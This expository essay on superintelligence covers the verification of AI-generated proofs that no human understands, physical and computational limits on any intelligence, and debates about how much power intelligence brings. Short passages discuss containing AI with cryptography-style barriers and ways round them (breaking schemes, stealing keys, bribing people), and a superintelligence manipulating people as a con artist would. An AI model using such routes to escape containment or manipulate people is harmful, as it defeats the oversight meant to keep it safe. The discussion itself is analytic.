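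A model's account of its reasoning can help people understand it, but may leave out the important step. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked for years on quantum parallel repetition, the question of how quickly the chance of winning a game falls when players who share entangled particles must win many copies of it at once. An OpenAI model got past the point where his paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes the reasoning document that came with the proof as "interesting but opaque". It states the problem, makes "a leap of intuition", and then shows by calculation that the leap works.

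### Why checking can be easier than discovering

People may be able to confirm that a machine's answer is right even if nobody can say how the machine found it. Suppose the problem is to find whether any of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47, 52, 66 and 79 add up to exactly 150. There are 255 combinations to try, but if somebody suggests 14, 23, 47 and 66, checking that answer takes only three additions.

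Sixty numbers have more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 36 years to try them all. Faster methods take far fewer steps, but still vastly more than checking a proposed answer, which takes at most 59 additions.

The check works only when the answer is yes. If a machine reports that no combination adds up to the target, it has no comparably short proof to offer. In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to check claims like this, called an interactive proof. A weak verifier asks a strong prover a series of random questions, which the prover would almost certainly fail to answer correctly if its claim were false.

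For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If she does get 20 in a row right, he can be justifiably sure that the balls differ in colour, though he still can't see the difference.

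The same trick works for long calculations. Suppose a machine has to add up f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y over all the cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9, but the machine outputs 10.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The honest answer is 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 for the two values of x, and these add up to 9. To defend its total of 10, the machine has to give a different line, such as 8x + 1.
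2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The machine's line gives 41, while the true value is 36. The machine now has to defend the false claim that f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) add up to 41.
3. The verifier does the same with y. She then has a number for each variable, so she works out f at that single point herself and compares it with what the machine's last answer implies.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random choice gives the machine's false answer at most one chance in 101 of going undetected. The method saves no work with two variables, but with 100 it lets the verifier replace a sum of about 10<sup>30</sup> values with 100 rounds and one calculation of f, if f is equally simple in each variable.

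In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check any answer that a prover could find using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the search took. That includes the claim that no combination in the puzzle adds up to 150.

These results would help people use a superintelligence's answers without trusting it, but they apply only to exact claims. Nobody knows how to turn a claim such as "this policy will make people happier" into a sum. Like the colour-blind man, the verifier learns that the claim is true but not what makes it true.

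### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn a machine's ideas, not only check its answers. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people apparently did not.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates positions where AlphaZero follows a certain plan from positions where it doesn't. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at choosing the right moves after training on examples of the concept, which suggested the concept could be taught. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between strong human players, which suggested it was new.

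Four top grandmasters then worked on puzzles based on these concepts, first without help. Next they studied puzzles with AlphaZero's choice of moves shown, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

Nobody explained AlphaZero's concepts to the four players in words, so they must have picked up something general from examples. With so few players, luck and practice could account for part of the gain. The choice of concepts also made success more likely, because the researchers had discarded every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that the best human players can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn.

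### Whether anyone understands the proofs of 2026

Mathematics now has much larger examples. In October 2026, the day after OpenAI released hundreds of results, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood "just about *any* of these proofs". The proof assistant Lean had already checked many of them.

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the statement in the code is the one they intended, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Somebody could easily write this in Lean with "natural numbers" in place of "positive whole numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so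 the statement in the code would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A slip that produces a true statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

About 290 OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, but Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. Sometimes the statement alone is hard to check. The company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

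An outside committee faced this problem with OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. Yang and Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954, according to *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), on the physics blog 4 gravitons. The pure version describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof establishes that this version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a famous prize problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

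A committee of five experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof and gave its view in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They say that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

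Writing those tests required understanding the theorem, since only somebody who knows what Yang–Mills theory has to be like can notice that a definition also allows something else. But the committee could have understood the theorem without following the 1,147 pages. So people had checked more of the proof than they had understood, and the committee's members still plan meetings to help physicists understand the work.

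A result on minimum spanning trees went further. Suppose a company wants to connect towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. One simple method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and adds each one unless it would form a loop. But sorting the links takes longer than reading them, and computer scientists had wondered for decades whether a method without random choices could finish in time proportional to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

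They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They verified, simplified and clarified the work. Verifying can be mechanical, but clarifying an argument for others requires knowing which steps are essential and which can be dropped. So these three probably understood the algorithm, though they say they contributed very little to inventing it. If so, it is a clear example of an idea that people could understand but had not found themselves.

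The mathematicians who shortened the proof behind OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture did something similar. They regarded it as a genuinely new breakthrough, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026). Terence Tao said another AI-generated paper had "inadvertently" highlighted a tighter connection between two areas of mathematics, so people can sometimes learn more from a proof than anyone deliberately put into it.

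Yuen guessed that he could check all the calculations in the parallel-repetition proof in an afternoon and still not know why anybody would have tried that approach, what else the techniques could prove, or what the result implies about quantum information. He doesn't consider these questions unanswerable, since he wrote that he didn't understand the proof *yet*. The tricks in it were probably familiar to specialists in a neighbouring field.

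None of these cases involves an idea that people failed to learn despite sustained effort. The cases are also weeks or months old, and they come from systems that learned mathematics largely from human writing. A superintelligence with concepts of its own might be much harder to understand.

### Human comprehension as the slow step

Incomprehensibility could also hold up progress if people insist on understanding every result before they use it. They may then become the slowest part of science.

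OpenAI's model wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the formal check was complete on 16 October, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. On 25 November, 77 days after the model wrote the proof, the committee announced that it had finished checking the first submission. If the formal check had gone a thousand times faster, it would have taken under an hour instead of 37 days, but the whole process would still have taken about 40 days.

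Part of that delay was deliberate, because the committee held back the material while it worked. A mathematicians' advisory group objected that "understanding should develop in the open" (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). More readers would probably have shortened the delay, but few specialists can follow such work, and the number of results is growing. On 23 November alone, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture about algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, and the spanning-tree paper also appeared.

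Suppose AI systems produce 100 important results a month and specialists can understand 10 of them. The backlog then grows by 90 a month. If the systems work twice as fast, it grows by 190 a month, and specialists still understand only 10.

AI can also speed up the reading. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which someone could read in under a month at the same pace. The length of the first version therefore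 didn't show how hard the idea is. Lean code is still a poor explanation at any length, but models can help with that too. Moshkovitz, for example, had one collect claims scattered across the Unique Games paper.

People can also choose to use a result without understanding it. An engineer can use the spanning-tree algorithm without knowing why it works. In mathematics this is fairly safe, provided that somebody has checked the statement and a computer has checked the proof. It is much riskier when a machine recommends a medical treatment or a change in the law. Nobody can state the goal in these cases as exactly as a theorem, so there is no quick way to check the proposal, and anyone who skips the slow work of understanding it has to trust the machine.

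## Limits that bind any intelligence

If magic means breaking the laws of nature, no superintelligence could perform it. But flying and talking across an ocean once sounded like magic, and those laws allow both. How magical a superintelligence's abilities could seem therefore depends largely on how much the laws rule out.

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind a superintelligence. Three come from fundamental physics, logic and the theory of computation. The other three are that nobody can know or measure everything, that some arrangements of matter are impossible to make, and that experiments and building work take time.

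### Distance and heat

Nothing can carry information faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres per second. This matters more to a fast mind than to a slow one. A signal from London to Sydney, 17,000 kilometres away, takes at least 57 milliseconds, which people hardly notice. For minds that think a million times faster than people, that delay would be like 16 hours. A very fast mind would therefore have to fit into a small space or work as a loose group of separate minds.

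Computing also takes energy. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible starting states become one, and the lost distinction has to turn up somewhere else as disorder, in the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, E is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

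Present computers are far from this limit. A chip that draws 700 watts and does 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second uses, per operation, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip could in principle become 240,000 times more efficient. A computer that never erased anything could do better still, because the limit applies only to erasing.

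Landauer's formula rules out some kinds of brute force. Suppose a machine tries every possible 256-bit key to a coded message and erases just one bit per guess. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> keys, so at room temperature it would need the Sun's entire output for nearly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. However, a cleverer machine might find a method that avoids trying every key, and the formula has no bearing on whether such a method exists.

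### The halting problem

Some computer programs stop and others run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which will happen.

Suppose somebody had a program H that took any program and its input, and always answered correctly whether the program would stop. She could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does two things:

1. It uses H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
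2. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.

Now she gives D its own text as input. If H outputs that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H outputs that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

The proof assumes nothing about H except that it is a program, so it covers any superintelligence that runs on a computer. (Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. A mind that used such physics might escape the proof, but nobody has found any.)

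Turing's result rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but people can still settle particular cases. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. For more than 300 years, nobody could have said whether such a program would ever stop. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which means the program would run forever.

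The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

The halting problem helps to explain why. Suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and settled whether each program stops. Given any program, a computer could go through all possible proofs one by one until it found the one that settled whether that program stops. It would then be doing what H was supposed to do, which is impossible. So axioms that prove only true statements must leave the question open for some programs.

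A statement that one set of axioms leaves open may follow from a stronger set, so Gödel's theorem doesn't identify any question that no mind could ever answer. It also doesn't show that people can reason in ways machines can't. Some philosophers have argued that it does, because a person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, while a machine confined to the axioms can't. But the person can see this only if she knows that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that knew the same thing could draw the same conclusion. Nor has the incompleteness of arithmetic been an obstacle to practical work such as developing vaccines.

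### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The limits from the theory of computation seem more serious, because they apply to ordinary tasks. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips to choose from, and each extra city multiplies that number. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast solution method. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproved in late November 2026.

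Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, thinks that any superintelligence would face hard problems everywhere. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), he writes that the results about these problems hold however smart the machines are. He suggests that people who want to contain AI should base their barriers on hard problems, as cryptographers do.

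*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, replies that these results hold only under narrow conditions. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the exact best answer in every case. The problem may be much easier for someone who can accept an approximate answer or doesn't need to solve every case. Researchers have found the exact shortest trip through 85,900 cities, because the cases that come up in practice are rarely the worst ones. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest, and closing that gap would save a delivery company almost nothing.

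One can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint white lines on the floor for it to follow.

Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. This shared limit doesn't narrow the gap between them. To defeat humanity, Aaronson says, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than evolution gave people.

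Adams's argument is stronger where only an exact answer will do and an opponent chooses the problem. A nearly correct decryption key is useless, unlike a route that is nearly the shortest. His barriers would therefore have to resemble encryption, and their strength would depend on whether the underlying problems really are hard to solve.

### A proven floor for matrix multiplication

Computer scientists have seldom been able to prove that a useful task needs much more work than reading the question and writing out the answer. They now have such a proof for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in today's AI models.

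A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method means computing n<sup>2</sup> entries with n multiplications each, or n<sup>3</sup> multiplications in total, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks, and the same method works on the blocks, then on the blocks within those, and so on. Doubling n then makes the job only seven times as long, and the total grows roughly as n<sup>2.81</sup>.

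The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it released a proof that nothing lower is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the second proof works. An algorithm that beat 9/4 could be used to shrink certain networks that check whether the words in a list are all different. Repeating the process would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm exists.

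For matrices with a million rows, the exponents give these totals if one ignores constant factors:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations for a million rows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 2.371 | Best known before autumn 2026 | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 2.25 | Proven floor | 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 10<sup>12</sup> |

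The earlier methods were already within a factor of about five of the lower limit at this size, so no superintelligence will find the further thirtyfold reduction that many researchers thought possible.

Even the fivefold gain may never be achieved on a real computer. The October proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) quotes its statement that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Rafael Pass has since described an explicit method in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), but a method with a lower exponent can still be slower on every matrix anyone will use if each step has enough overhead. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

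The floor is the least arithmetic needed to get the exact product of any two matrices. It isn't a limit on what AI can do, because engineers can still build faster chips, accept approximate answers, take advantage of matrices that are mostly zeros, or design an AI model that multiplies fewer matrices.

### Pinball and the weather

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could work out the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no real intelligence could come close to this, because it would know the present only approximately. In a chaotic system, small errors in that knowledge grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless.

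*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round posts of radius 2 cm, with gaps of 5 cm between them. If the ball strikes a post a small distance d to one side of the planned spot, the surface there is angled differently by at least d/2 (with d in centimetres and the angle in radians). The ball leaves at twice that angle from its planned path, so after crossing the 5 cm to the next post it is off by at least 5d.

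The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may miss the next post. Starting with a smaller error doesn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. No intelligence, however great, can predict the ball's path much beyond 12 bounces.

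Better instruments help little before that point. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds only about four more.

The same arithmetic applies to weather. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely allows about ten more doublings (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024), which extends the forecast by about 20 days. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds about 40 days. Real forecasts gain less, because errors in small gusts and eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

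Forecasts can still improve before they reach this limit. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. If errors doubled every two days, gaining a day would require errors about 30% smaller. The extra day is valuable to a town deciding whether to evacuate, but it is far short of the perfect prediction Laplace imagined.

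Chaos also leaves many averages predictable. We can predict that July in Cairo will be hotter than January next year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept this but add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger then argues that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. This is the weakest step in his argument, and his own example counts against it. Professional pinball players, he writes, catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so that it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table.

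In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter argues that control can take the place of prediction. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, placing it within a tenth of a millimetre of where she wanted it. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before her next nudge, when she would correct it. She could keep the ball among the posts for as long as she liked without predicting more than one bounce ahead. The commenter says fusion reactors work in a similar way. The hot gas inside is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't keep correcting it.

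This kind of control requires constant access. A player who launches the ball and walks away is again limited to 12 bounces. A tiny push can have a huge effect on a chaotic system, so the reply also argues that such systems are especially easy to steer. That is true if one knows which push to give, but working this out for a distant effect takes the same kind of prediction that chaos prevents. Someone steering a hurricane would probably have to keep pushing it, and would need very good measurements throughout.

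Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, since it couldn't predict exactly how they would respond. This unpredictability seems to offer little protection. A con artist can't predict exactly what his victim will say either, but he listens to each answer and adjusts his story.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more generally that if chaos were enough to stop a mind from planning, people couldn't plan either. People have managed to plan by finding the regular parts of the world. A superintelligence's advantage would depend on how much regularity people have missed, and the mathematics of chaos doesn't settle that.

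### Limits that people had only assumed

A limit that experts believe in is much less secure than one they have proved. In autumn 2026 several such beliefs turned out to be wrong, some because they overestimated what is possible and others because they underestimated it.

The belief that matrix multiplication has an exponent of 2 was too optimistic, whereas the Exponential Time Hypothesis was too pessimistic. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so a better method could lower the exponent only as far as cn. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method, found by a Claude model, whose exponent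 grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the method's two versions beats trying every combination only for puzzles with at least 2<sup>131071</sup> choices or conditions. The observable universe has fewer than 2<sup>300</sup> atoms. So an assumed limit fell, but the method doesn't help anyone solve real puzzles faster.

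The weakness in HAWK was of more practical interest. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real signatures were at risk.

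Halving a key's strength in bits reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. A scheme that is supposed to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break would then take 2<sup>64</sup>, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

This is awkward for Adams, who had written three months earlier that serious people mostly don't worry about AI making cryptography obsolete. One broken candidate doesn't show that the others will be broken, but nearly all the codes in use depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. HAWK's two years without a successful attack showed only that the people who tried had failed to break it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects AI to find algorithms that break some codes now in use.

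Aaronson also feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would confirm the best-known assumed limit, but it wouldn't show that existing codes are safe. It would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, and a code needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key.

One old method of encryption, the one-time pad, does have a proven guarantee of secrecy. The sender shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by a random amount, and uses each random amount only once. An eavesdropper who intercepts QXJRT learns nothing about which five-letter word it stands for, because every word fits some sequence of shifts and all the sequences were equally likely. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power would learn nothing more from those letters. It might still steal the list of shifts, bribe the recipient or read the message before the sender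 encrypts it. Gwern likewise notes that intelligence agencies often get what they want by tampering with a computer instead of solving the mathematical problem that protects it.

### Whether particular feats are possible

Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

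Whether a feat is possible sometimes depends on how it is described. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos could make it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to simulate a brain on an ordinary computer, because tiny details inside a neuron may affect what the whole brain does. They are probably right if the aim is to predict exactly what a certain woman will say next month. But a simulation that soon says different things from her may still think the way she does, just as two weather simulations can diverge and both be realistic.

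Missing information may prevent a superintelligence from bringing back some extinct species. If an animal left no DNA, a superintelligence might design something similar from drawings and bones, but it could not find out how close it had come.

No known physical law rules out a cure for ageing. Disorder tends to increase in a closed system, but a living body takes in energy and gets rid of heat, so it can repair itself. Some animals age far more slowly than people do. But this doesn't show that there is a treatment that would work in people, or how much intelligence it would take to find one.

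## How much power extreme intelligence would bring

If a cure for ageing is possible, finding it might take a superintelligence an afternoon or a century. How magical its powers seemed would depend greatly on how long it took. In this weaker sense of the word, an effect is magical if the people who see it can't explain or match it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used the word this way in his third law: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

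Most people can't explain how a phone works, but they don't consider it magic, because they know somebody can. So the interesting case is an effect that no human can explain or match.

### The superpower charge

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, disputed this view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that people who expect such an explosion regard intelligence as "a kind of superpower". He argued that if a better brain brought that much power, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought hopeless and would take over the world, which they don't do. Chollet attributes human ability mainly to civilisation, the books, tools and institutions that people inherit. He expects that a superhuman brain in a human body today would achieve little more than a smart person does.

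Chollet had mocked the idea of a being with almost supernatural power over its surroundings. In his point-by-point response, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

He also compared 2017 with 1517. Somebody from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house until the house got cold, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets that heat escape outdoors. Then it lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room.

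These two comparisons support different conclusions, because chimpanzees and humans have different brains, while people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. The difference between 1517 and 2017 came from five hundred years of experiments, instruments and books, which is how Chollet himself explains human power. A patient teacher could also have explained the air conditioner to a clockmaker in 1517, and it would then have stopped seeming magical. Still, the example shows that a large gap in knowledge can make a technology look magical. Whether a superintelligence could create such a gap quickly depends on how much of those five hundred years was spent thinking and how much was spent waiting for results.

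Chollet's argument from IQ is weaker, because people differ very little compared with how much minds could differ. Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for this. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex mental machinery therefore spreads only if nearly everybody already has nearly all of it, and Einstein's brain had the same basic parts as other people's. The limits of the cleverest humans don't show what a different kind of mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

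Yudkowsky's other counterexample is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. No human could do that alone. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which would take a person about 560 years without a break at an hour per game. It could learn this way because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, which is not true of a simulated patient.

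### How low the threshold for magic is

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some humans already seem magical to the rest of us. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, correctly identified Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, and got the number of floors and windows right. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering, using only a phone. The post concludes that if natural intelligence can do this, artificial intelligence could do far more.

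Several readers objected to the examples. The Rainbolt video shows a selection of his best guesses, and he says his skill comes largely from practice. Bank robbers surrounded by police are usually better off surrendering, so Voss may have talked them into acting in their own interest. The post also mentions the drug lord El Chapo, who ran his cartel from prison, but he had a brother outside to run it and suitcases of cash to bribe the guards.

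Another reader remarked that a camera can replace Wiltshire's memory, and that having such a memory would not make anyone a "god emperor". The main weakness of the argument is that an ability can amaze people without giving its owner power over them. A good conjuror does things that nobody in the audience can explain or match, but has no special power outside the theatre. The examples make it likely that a superintelligence would amaze people, but they don't help much in estimating what it could get done.

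A better argument from the same discussion is that a machine could have all these skills at once and run many copies of itself. A negotiator who is also a programmer, a lawyer and a chemist can carry out plans that four specialists could manage only if they trusted one another and found time to meet. Language models already have expert knowledge in many fields, so a machine with all these skills is a modest extrapolation. The power this combination would bring depends on what a plan requires besides skill.

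### Kelly and Pinker on waiting for results

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. The Technium gives ageing as an example. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the published research and thinking about it, because the research doesn't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, many of which will give contradictory results, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

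He argues that simulations don't remove the problem, because a simulation can only run faster than the real thing by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check, at the speed of the real thing, whether the missing part matters. But he accepts that simulations can narrow the options and that AI will speed up discovery significantly.

Pinker made the same point when he remarked that experiments would hold back an Einstein sped up a thousandfold. Space probes and clinical trials, he wrote, produce data "at a rate set by the world". Aaronson had already allowed for this. His simulated Einstein can suggest experiments to human physicists, but a one-week experiment would feel like 19 years to a mind running at that speed.

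Kelly's claim about the physicists is too strong. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Both results required earlier observations, but existing data can contain much more than people have found in them, and nobody knows how much a superintelligence could still extract.

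### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how little a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The term 1 − f stands for everything except thinking, and increasing s does nothing to reduce it.

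Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven years of trials. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to seven years, making it only 1.43 times as fast. The table shows the result for other projects.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
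| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) uses the 90% case to argue that self-improving AI would run into bottlenecks. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find, just as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s they approved less than one, so the number halved roughly every nine years. If AI made drug research ten times cheaper, it would undo about thirty years of this decline. The decline could then continue unless AI kept improving fast enough to offset it.

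Genewein and colleagues describe this as a race between two growth rates. A small difference between the rates decides the long-run outcome but is hard to measure early on.

Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist. In his reply to Chollet, he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster and who had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster, and that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

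These guesses are hard to reconcile under Amdahl's law. A speed-up of 50 from faster thinking means that thinking takes about 98% of the time, so faster computers should hardly help. For them to give a speed-up of around five, computing would have to take about 80% of the time. Yudkowsky could still be roughly right about both, because the law leaves out researchers' ability to replace computing with thinking and vice versa. With more time to think, they can design smaller experiments, and with faster computers they can try an idea instead of analysing it.

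### Fewer and better trials

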